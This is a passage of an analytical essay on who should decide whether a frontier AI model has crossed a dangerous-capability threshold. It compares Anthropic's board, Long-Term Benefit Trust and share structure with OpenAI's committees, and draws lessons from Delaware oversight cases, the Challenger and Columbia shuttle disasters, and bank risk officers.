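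The board had the legal right to act as it did. OpenAI's directors owed no duty to increase stockholders' profits, and nobody could outvote them. But employees could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them, so if the board had insisted on its decision, it might have been left with almost no employees. The directors had formal authority over who ran OpenAI, but people outside the board held much of the real authority.

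The 2023 episode doesn't show that a board can never overrule executives on safety. WilmerHale found a breakdown of trust, not a dispute about a dangerous model, and the directors gave the public almost no explanation. A board that reversed a single clearance could cite a failed test or a missing experiment. Some employees, particularly those who had run the tests, might agree, and few would resign over several weeks of extra safeguards. But if the reversal meant shelving the company's best model, the board might face the same pressure again.

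The episode shows the danger of relying on dismissal to correct a bad ruling. With the loss values used earlier, overturning a clearance reduces the expected loss by 21*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of a crossing. If *p* is 15%, the reduction is 2.15. A board should step in only if the reduction exceeds the loss that stepping in would cause.

Suppose that reversing one ruling does 0.5 units of harm through delay and ill feeling. The board should then step in when *p* is above 7.1%. If its only remedy is to dismiss the chief executive, and the turmoil does 10 units of harm, it should wait until *p* is above 52%. A board that can only dismiss will reasonably tolerate clearances it thinks are wrong. OpenAI's written power to reverse rulings helps with this problem, and Anthropic's policy contains no express equivalent.

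According to TIME, Anthropic's investors and customers spent the weekend of the crisis asking Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them that it couldn't. His answer reassured investors, but the harder a chief executive is to remove, the more the public needs another way to correct a mistaken ruling.

### What Delaware law requires of directors

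Anthropic and both parts of OpenAI are Delaware corporations. Delaware law puts a company under the direction of its board. Directors may delegate almost all of the work to officers and committees, but they must keep paying attention to it.

The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid roughly $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments for patient referrals. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for informing them about legal compliance. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors violate it if they fail altogether to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. An honest mistake doesn't violate the standard, which is why stockholders who bring such claims usually lose.

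In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court showed that stockholder suits over a board's failure of oversight can sometimes succeed. Ice cream made by the company, Blue Bell, had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to pass on warnings. The directors answered that the company had to comply with food regulations and that managers reported to them on operations in general. The court let the case proceed, reasoning that safety was critical to a company that made only food, so the directors themselves had to try to monitor it.

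The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't discuss safety regularly, and that management's reports dealt mostly with production and business. The court allowed the claims against the directors to go forward, and the parties then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings held only that the allegations, if true, justified a case, not that the directors were liable.

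Officers have a similar duty. In 2023, the Court of Chancery held that McDonald's former head of human resources had to watch for warning signs of sexual harassment and report them upwards. Most officers owe this duty within their own field, while a chief executive owes it for the whole company. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem once they learned of it.

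A court would probably regard dangerous capabilities as critical to an AI company. Anthropic would find it hard to argue otherwise, because it has warned that its technology might one day "kill up to 8 billion people", in the words of a Reuters report carried by KSL. Its directors therefore need regular reports on thresholds, time to discuss them, and some assurance that bad news will reach them. The chief executive has a legal duty to tell them about serious doubts over a clearance. It is less clear whether the Responsible Scaling Officer has the same duty, since version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy describes that person only as a designated member of staff, who may not be an officer in the legal sense.

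None of these cases requires the board to make each decision itself. The complaint against Boeing's directors was that they had no reliable way to find out whether anyone was dealing with the aircraft's safety. Nobody argued that they should have approved its flight-control software themselves. For the same reason, a board can let executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold if it follows how they decide and responds to warnings.

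The duty also does little to prevent a bad ruling. Suppose staff tell the board that a model has a 15% chance of having crossed a threshold, and the directors discuss this at length and support clearing it. Someone with a cut-off of 4.8% would think them reckless. But they had and used a reporting system, so they have probably met their duty. The law penalises directors who don't try to find out about a danger much more readily than those who know about it and accept too much risk.

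People harmed by a model can't rely on these lawsuits either, because stockholders bring them on the company's behalf, usually to recover the company's losses. The cases are also easiest to win when a company has broken a law, and until recently safety frameworks were mostly voluntary. A public benefit corporation's stockholders can sue over how directors balance its different interests, but a person harmed by a model would have to become a stockholder first, and in a listed company would need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

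### Is Anthropic's board independent enough?

In 2024 an Anthropic employee published a plan for the company's safety work that described the board as an independent final line of defence. The board would approve major decisions, such as releasing new frontier models, with support from the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners.

A critic replied that the board wasn't independent. Its four members were two executives, an investor and one other person. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, was helping to make the plans that the board was supposed to check. The critic added that the trust, which had the right to choose some directors, lacked expertise in AI safety at the time.

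A defender answered that by November 2024 the board would consist of the chief executive, one investor and three directors chosen by the trust, and that it was fair to call such a board independent. The critic doubted the timetable because the trust had taken months to fill its first seat and hadn't yet used its right to fill a second. The trust could also use one of its seats to keep the other executive, Daniela Amodei, on the board.

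The critic was right about the timing. According to Anthropic, trust-appointed directors became a majority only when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, well after November 2024. But the board now resembles the one the defender described much more closely. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Appoints Chris Liddell To Board Of Directors* lists five directors already serving when Liddell arrived: the two Amodeis, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. Liddell and Narasimhan bring the total to seven, and only the Amodeis are Anthropic executives.

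Those two still have considerable influence. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, chairs the board. KSL reports that she also sits on the committee for nominations and corporate governance. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that work, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board seats, so an executive can serve on the committee. Hastings is lead independent director, which gives the non-executives someone other than the chair to go to.

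Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, says that a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders can therefore keep themselves on the board as long as they hold that majority, although they can't fill most of its seats.

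Both Amodeis also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, including some stock options, Dario Amodei had about 245 million shares at the end of September 2026 and Daniela Amodei had about 241 million. If declaring a threshold crossed lowered the share price by one dollar, he would lose about $245 million and she about $241 million. They may be willing to accept such a loss, but their financial stake is a strong reason not to let them decide alone whether the board should object.

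The legal duties of the two companies' directors differ too. An Anthropic director has to balance stockholders' interests against others, and so could lawfully give some weight to what a declaration would cost investors. An OpenAI director could do so only by showing that the mission would suffer.

On balance, Anthropic's present board is independent enough to review a determination, and probably to reverse one, if the two executives don't vote. The larger problem is that it has no explicit power to do so. The people debating this in 2024 assumed the board would sign off on new models. By May 2025, the written policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and required only that they send the board their papers before deployment.

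### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic now has a board committee for safety and risk. Its members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's report on the October 2026 filing. Neither works for Anthropic, so the committee avoids the main fault of OpenAI's first such committee, where most members worked for OpenAI.

Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Drug companies must show that a product is safe before selling it, often using trials with unclear results, so he should recognise a weak argument for clearing a model. His experience is most relevant to the biological threshold and least relevant to automated AI research. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and a White House deputy chief of staff. He is well placed to ask whether the company followed its procedures and how a government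 might respond if a model crossed a threshold. Neither has a background in testing AI models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the same could be said of this committee. That needn't disqualify it, because much of what a board decides isn't technical. Staff can estimate the chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and directors can decide how much of a chance is acceptable. But directors also need to know whether the estimate is reliable. In the Astra case, they would have needed to understand why one group of experts broke into hardened software with the same model that had failed in another firm's tests.

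OpenAI's committee is somewhat stronger here. Kolter studies machine learning, and Nakasone used to run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, experience that is useful for a ruling on hacking. None of the four members named in 2024 was a biologist. Directors can fill such gaps by hiring advisers. When OpenAI set up the committee, it said it would consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity official. Such advisers are most useful for a threshold ruling if the directors choose them and they report to the directors, since executives could otherwise pick people who share their tolerance for risk.

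### How often directors can meet

Quarterly meetings are too slow for threshold rulings, but a committee of two or four people can hold a call on the day a report arrives. Finding time to read the report is harder. OpenAI's framework includes a fast track for urgent risks. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a report quickly, and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. The board's committee has no part in that process. Leaving it out is reasonable when executives are adding safeguards, because directors can examine the decision later, but it would be risky if executives used the fast track to clear a model.

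Suppose a director spends five hours a week on the company, or 260 hours a year, and half of that goes to safety. If the company tests ten models a year against six thresholds each, the director has about two hours for each of the sixty rulings. That is enough to read a summary, but not to question the testers or follow a disagreement among experts. If only six of the sixty are close and the director leaves the rest to executives, the director can spend nearly 22 hours on each close case.

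If executives decide which cases are close enough to send to the board, the board won't see rulings that executives are confident about but got wrong. A company could instead send the board every case in which a test result passed its warning mark, an internal reviewer dissented, or staff put the chance that the model had crossed the threshold above an agreed figure. Directors could also pick a few of the remaining clearances at random. If they checked six of 54, any given mistaken clearance would have only an 11% chance of being picked, but executives wouldn't know in advance which of their rulings the board would read in full.

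## What a long-term benefit trust can and cannot decide

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the company's directors but don't decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If they think the executives have wrongly cleared a model, they can ask for information, request an outside review or replace directors, but they can't overturn the decision.

### How trustees get their seats

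Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time to revise the legal structure and look for members. Its board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search.

The trustees now elect their own successors, and each serves for one year. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, compares this with how some hospitals choose directors. It explains that short terms make the trustees re-evaluate each other often.

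Unlike members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Anthropic's trustees don't need the chief executive's approval to stay on, so he can't remove one who asks awkward questions. The trustees must consult him and the directors about appointments and consider their views, but he can't block a candidate.

The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but they still can't pursue safety without regard to stockholders' interests. Unlike most trusts, which exist for particular beneficiaries, this one is a "purpose trust", which exists to advance a stated aim. It shares Anthropic's aim of balancing stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with the company's public mission.

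Morley and colleagues write that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They mention no such right for people whom a dangerous model might harm. Stockholders might therefore take trustees to court for being too cautious, but the people put at risk by lenient trustees would probably have no way to challenge them.

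### Who the trustees are

Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems acting as people intend. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the trust.

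Only Shah remains. The current trustees, as listed by Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, are:

- Shah, still the chair, who was previously a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026.
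- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026 and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security.

The fifth seat is empty.

These four trustees could contribute a lot to a threshold ruling. Stubbs should be able to find a weak step in a statistical argument, and Fontaine knows how governments think about weapons. But none of them made a career in AI safety or testing AI models. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic emphasised what he could teach it about AI's effects on workers and economies, which has little to do with whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

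Turnover is another difficulty. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, two of the four trustees had served for less than six months. Frequent elections help trustees stay independent of the company, but when a trustee leaves after a year or two, the trust loses whatever they have learned about how the company's tests go wrong.

### From one director to four

The trust's main power is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, which it can do because it holds a special class of stock called Class T. Under the original plan, it would choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

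On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan to the board and that trust-appointed directors were now a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record in an online discussion, asked whether Anthropic had kept its promise and answered "Kinda". The trust's stock now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

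A director chosen by the trust isn't its delegate. All seven directors have to balance the same three interests, and the trustees can't cast a director's vote. The trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To correct a clearance against the executives' wishes, trustees would have to go through the board:

1. The trustees learn of the clearance and conclude that it is wrong.
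2. They persuade the directors they elected, or replace those who disagree.
3. The board presses the chief executive to reconsider, or appoints a new one.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make a new determination.

If the other three directors support the executives, all four trust-elected directors have to vote together to overrule them. If one of the four is unconvinced, the executives' decision stands until the trustees find a replacement for that director.

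This could take a long time. In the earlier example, a model with a 15% chance of having crossed the threshold causes 0.15 units of expected harm each week it runs without safeguards. After eight weeks the total is 1.2 units, more than all the harm from a needless declaration.

The trustees' power to remove directors can still influence a ruling even if they never use it. Directors who know that the trustees care about a ruling may question it more closely, and a chief executive who expects this may prepare a better case. But this works only if the trustees learn of a doubtful ruling in time to act.

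### What trustees learn about a ruling

Class T stock entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions, which Morley and colleagues describe as key actions by the board that may materially affect Anthropic's business or organisation. This right probably doesn't cover threshold determinations, because the executives make them rather than the board. The trustees hear about those determinations through the Responsible Scaling Policy instead.

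The trustees also have a broad right to ask for information and resources that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. This seems to cover raw test results, internal criticism of a report and perhaps help from technical staff. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work whose burden clearly outweighs its value to the trust. If the trustees asked for one more biology experiment, they and Anthropic could therefore disagree about whether the answer would be worth the expense.

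Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, gave the trustees more. Anthropic lists three changes:

- Trustees can request an external review of a Risk Report.
- Trustees have the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers.
- Anthropic must give the trustees regular briefings.

The powers to request an outside review and approve the reviewers are the most useful of these for threshold rulings. A review gives trustees a source of information other than the executives, and the right of approval makes it harder for executives to choose a lenient reviewer. The company still proposes the reviewers, so it decides which candidates the trustees consider. Anthropic also says the trustees can "request" a review, which leaves open whether the company could decline.

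A review of a Risk Report may also come too late to affect a particular ruling. Suppose the executives clear a model just after one report comes out, the next appears six months later, and an outside review then takes eleven weeks, as METR's study of automated research did. The trustees would get the reviewer's opinion about 37 weeks after the clearance. They could ask questions earlier, and Anthropic sometimes reports on individual models between regular reports, but new models come out much more often than regular reports do.

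Neither these changes nor any later revision up to version 3.4 lets trustees determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Trustees come closest in the special case that GovAI describes, where the trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report that relies on the risk other developers already impose. They can refuse approval, but they are judging whether Anthropic may go ahead despite a risk, not whether its model has crossed a threshold.

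### The founders' votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate ownership from control.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
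| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The founders' stock is a single share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that its weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues new Class A shares, so the founders keep their majority even if they sell more of the company. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, and any four can usually direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they can't form a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes. Dario Amodei therefore doesn't control the share alone, but he needs only three co-founders to agree with him.

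Stockholders don't vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the 50.1% has no direct effect on that decision. The founders can elect three directors, who can't outvote the other four. If the trust's directors stayed united and the trust kept its stock, they could, on paper, outvote the founders' directors in a dispute about a threshold.

This balance will shift if the founders leave. Their special share starts to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days. Anthropic takes the share back without payment 450 days later, according to Libnanews. The trust would then keep its majority, and Class A holders would elect the remaining directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, a structure that companies have used to resist hostile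 takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point.

### What the share sale changed

Anthropic completed its public share sale in November 2026, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion including a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting stock that employees have yet to receive. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November.

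The timing provides some evidence of how investors react to a declaration. On 10 November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share and told investors that the threshold for automated AI research had been met. Eight days later, it priced the shares above that range. Many things affect the price of a new stock, and some buyers may have taken the declaration as proof that Anthropic's models were valuable. Still, a declaration evidently doesn't always frighten investors. They might react worse to one that forced the company to withdraw a popular model.

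The sale also makes the cost of an unwelcome ruling more visible, because the share price can fall within minutes of an announcement. The founders generally can't sell their shares for up to a year, so a brief fall might matter little to them, but a lasting loss of customers would matter.

Anthropic's spending plans add to the pressure. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with nearly $70 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could pay the next year's bills even if a model were seriously delayed, but it will need a great deal of revenue in later years. Trustees would have to consider that need, since the trust's purpose includes stockholders' interests.

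On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a statement reported in the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but a chief executive's promise to resist pressure lasts only as long as that person stays in the job and keeps to it. A body such as the trust is useful mainly if that promise fails.

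### Who could change or remove the trust

A trust that stockholders can abolish has less real authority than its formal powers suggest. The original documents allowed three ways to make major changes:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on them.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on them, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make them without the trustees' consent.

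Anthropic called the supermajority route a "failsafe". It argued that stockholders needed a way to fix a serious mistake because the trust was an experiment and people rarely get such a design right the first time. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. In June 2026, before Anthropic published its new share structure, Fortune (2026) still reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

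Some reports put the required supermajority at 85%, but neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues gave a number when they described the trust in 2023. It is also hard to judge from that figure how secure the trust is without knowing whose votes count. If it meant 85% of general votes in the listed company, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, which is about 70% of the Class A vote. They would already have some of that, because they own roughly 1.7 billion Class A shares. Outside investors could not reach even a simple majority without the founders.

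Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus differently, concluding that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, though the employees' Class E stock carries votes only on limited matters. If he is right, public investors might have no part in the decision, and the figure of 85% of ordinary votes would not show how secure the trust is. Libnanews also reports that the conditions for amending Class T stock are separate from the rules for ordinary votes.

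On either reading, the main threat to the trust now comes from the founders, who are best placed to remove it, perhaps with their staff. They include the chief executive, whose rulings the trust is supposed to help check. Early critics worried about outside investors, and TIME asked in 2024 whether Anthropic could withstand companies such as Amazon and Google, but those two now hold mainly non-voting stock.

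The outcome of an employee vote would be uncertain. Many of Anthropic's staff presumably joined because they care about safety, and they might defend trustees who challenged a careless clearance. But they might also side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees would have a vote, so they could turn against the trustees without having to threaten anything.

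Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's stock, and told investors that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, even if someone who didn't share that purpose acquired the stock. But nobody independent of the company would then be choosing most of the directors.

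### Is the trust powerless?

The best-known sceptical argument appeared on the blog AI Lab Watch before Anthropic had published much about the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Anthropic has since answered part of this. Its prospectus describes the share classes, the trust has the board majority it was promised, and the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust a role in outside reviews. Anthropic also warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors who bought shares after that warning will find it harder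 to complain that they expected profit to come first.

The sceptics' point about evidence still has force, because outsiders can't tell a trust that influences decisions in private from one that never objects. A formal power may be real even if nobody has used it, but a single published dispute in which trustees changed the company's plans would be better evidence of their influence than another description of their powers.

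In the closest example, trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout of its Claude Mythos model. If so, they used their advisory role on a serious safety question, which counts against the view that the trust is only for show. CNA describes that role as advising leadership on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society. But limiting a rollout is a decision about release, not about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and executives could refuse the advice. If the executives already favoured a limited release, the trustees may have made little difference.

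In 2023 Anthropic said that the trust would deal with long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models carefully. It never promised that the trust would rule on individual models, and it said it wasn't ready to recommend the arrangement to others. Judged against those aims, the trust is working roughly as planned. It looks weak mainly when people expect it to stop a particular model, and Anthropic encourages that expectation by calling the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI".

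For a ruling on one model, OpenAI's arrangement seems stronger on paper than Anthropic's. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to act through directors. State attorneys general can defend the committee's powers, although one commentator told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the 2025 agreement to help it sell shares. But Anthropic's trust is more separate from the company, since most of the Foundation's directors may also sit on the board of OpenAI's business. Anthropic's structure is better, according to an academic paper that Fortune discusses, though not because Anthropic has solved the conflict between mission and money.

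### The case for letting trustees decide

One reason to let trustees decide whether a model has crossed a threshold is that they lose no money by saying it has. This could make them too cautious, but the trust's purpose should guard against that because it requires them to consider stockholders as well as the public. That amounts to requiring them to use the 4.8% cut-off from the earlier example, which counts both kinds of harm in full.

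Trustees are also better protected than the Responsible Scaling Officer, since they have other careers and don't work for the chief executive. They are less protected against the trust being abolished, which would probably become more likely if they began to block important models.

The trustees' main weakness in making this decision is knowing much less than the executives. If two groups of experts got conflicting results from the same model, as happened with GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's trustees could ask for an explanation, but they would probably hear it first from the company's staff. If that explanation was wrong, they would need an outside expert or an unusually good question to find out.

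A veto over clearances would require less knowledge than making every determination, because trustees could only add safeguards. Whether the veto would do more good than harm depends on how reliable the executives are. Suppose the executives want to clear 100 models and, as before, a missed crossing counts as 20 units of harm and a needless declaration as 1. Suppose also that trustees with a fair understanding of the evidence would block three-quarters of the wrong clearances and a quarter of the sound ones, while trustees with no understanding would block half of each.

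| Wrong clearances out of 100 | Loss with no veto | Loss with fairly well-informed trustees | Loss with uninformed trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 72.5 | 145 |
| 2 | 40 | 34.5 | 69 |

If ten clearances in 100 are wrong, a veto reduces the loss even when the trustees are uninformed, because the executives are clearing models that a careful person would treat as dangerous. If only two are wrong, uninformed trustees make things much worse, and fairly well-informed ones help only a little. A veto is therefore good protection against reckless executives, but it is a poor way to improve on the decisions of careful ones. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often its clearances are wrong.

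The trustees also have limited time. Shah and Fontaine each run an organisation, and Stubbs is a professor, so none of them can be on call for Anthropic as its executives are. They couldn't follow every test on every model, but they could probably handle a few close cases a year, especially if they had the right to demand information and an outside reviewer they trusted.

The empty seat also matters if trustees are to vote on rulings, because four people can split evenly. If action requires a majority, a tie would keep the extra safeguards on if the trust had to approve each clearance. But if the trust could only veto clearances, a tie would let the model go ahead without those safeguards, even though half of the trustees thought it was dangerous.

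## What comparable decisions in other industries show

Space agencies, banks and drug companies must also decide whether it is safe enough to proceed, often with incomplete evidence and a lot of money at stake. They have divided the decision among managers, specialist officers and outside committees, much as an AI company might.

### The launch of Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had at first advised against the launch. The officials who gave final approval didn't know this.

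NASA reviewed each shuttle launch at four levels. Contractors certified their own parts in writing at level IV, and project managers at NASA's centres reviewed them at level III. The shuttle programme manager handled the level II review, and the associate administrator for space flight chaired the final review at level I.

The afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Cold makes rubber stiffer, so the O-rings would take longer to seal the joint. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past some of them. In a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

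NASA's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at the Marshall Space Flight Center, said the data didn't change the existing case for flying. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Gas had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F, which weakened the engineers' evidence that the cold was to blame. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's specialists on the seals, couldn't quantify his concern when asked.

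Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. They asked for five minutes and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Mason and Lund, then made the decision. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended a launch.

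Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol couldn't do.

Reversing the burden of proof can change a ruling even if nobody changes their view of the evidence. In the earlier example, someone who counts all of the harm would declare a crossing once its probability passed 4.8%. Someone who waits for 95% certainty that a model is dangerous acts as though a needless declaration were 19 times as bad as a missed crossing. A model with a 15% chance of being over the threshold gets stronger safeguards under the 4.8% rule but does not get them under the 95% rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy put the burden on whoever wanted a clearance. NASA normally put it on whoever wanted to launch, but one evening of pressure from a major customer reversed it.

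The engineers' objections also never reached the people with the right to decide. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that he had chosen not to refer the matter to level II. Late that night he and Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the level II manager, and warned him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They didn't mention the O-rings, which Mulloy regarded as a level III issue that Marshall and Thiokol had resolved. Jesse Moore, the level I official, didn't hear of the objections either. Nor did the launch director, who said he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known.

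In July 1985, after earlier damage to the seals, NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches. Mulloy had waived it six times in a row, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy's project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it left erosion out of the anomaly reports it sent to Aldrich. The Rogers Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol "finally treated" the seal problem "as an acceptable flight risk".

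*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the Commission blamed communication and management at Marshall, and that this explanation has dominated discussion of the accident. Some managers remembered the evening differently. Hardy said everyone on the call had been free to speak, and Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him. Both may have been sincere, but an open question at the end of a meeting is a poor way to find out what junior staff think. When Reinartz ended the call by asking whether anyone disagreed, the engineers, whose own managers had just overruled them, said nothing.

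An AI company could easily repeat this pattern. A board's right to decide is of little use if a manager two levels down can treat a doubtful test result as routine. The comparison is weaker in other respects. A launch has a scheduled time, but a decision about a capability threshold usually doesn't. The Challenger mistake was also obvious within 73 seconds of launch, while a wrongly cleared model may show no sign of the error for years.

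### Columbia and the independent technical authority

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Insulating foam had struck and damaged its wing during launch. Warwick reported that investigators found a "broken safety culture", similar to that before the Challenger disaster, in which cost and schedule took priority over safety. One investigator, Stephen Turcotte, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

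The investigators recommended an independent technical authority. According to the text carried by Spaceflight Now, it would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs.

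The failures before Challenger involved very similar powers. Mulloy could waive the constraint on his own project, and his project team also decided that erosion wasn't an anomaly. An AI company makes similar preliminary decisions, such as whether a new model differs enough from the last one to need full testing. Whoever makes these decisions can prevent a difficult determination from coming up.

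A task group that checked NASA's response thought it met the intent of the recommendations, according to findings carried by SpaceRef. NASA had put the authority in its Chief Engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. It is hard to tell how much this helped. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before NASA retired it in 2011. But it had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already about two in three.

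NASA could make its engineers independent of the shuttle programme because headquarters ran many other programmes and didn't depend on any one launch. An AI company's leaders depend on the few models that their staff are testing. Even with a protected budget, a Responsible Scaling Officer would still work for a chief executive who needs those models to succeed. The officer would be comparably independent only if the board or the trust provided their funding and job security.

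### Risk officers in banks

Unlike the shuttle, which was a single programme, banks can be compared under different rules, because they entered the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 with different ways of controlling risk. Many had a chief risk officer, an executive who looks for dangerous exposures across the whole bank and may have to restrain colleagues whose bonuses depend on taking risks.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into an index:

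- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director with financial experience sat on the board's risk committee
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk during it. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with a reduction of between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the statistical model. The average bank's shares fell by 4.7% on those bad days, so the reduction was roughly 0.25 to 0.62 percentage points. That is a useful gain, but a bank with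 a strong risk officer could still lose a great deal.

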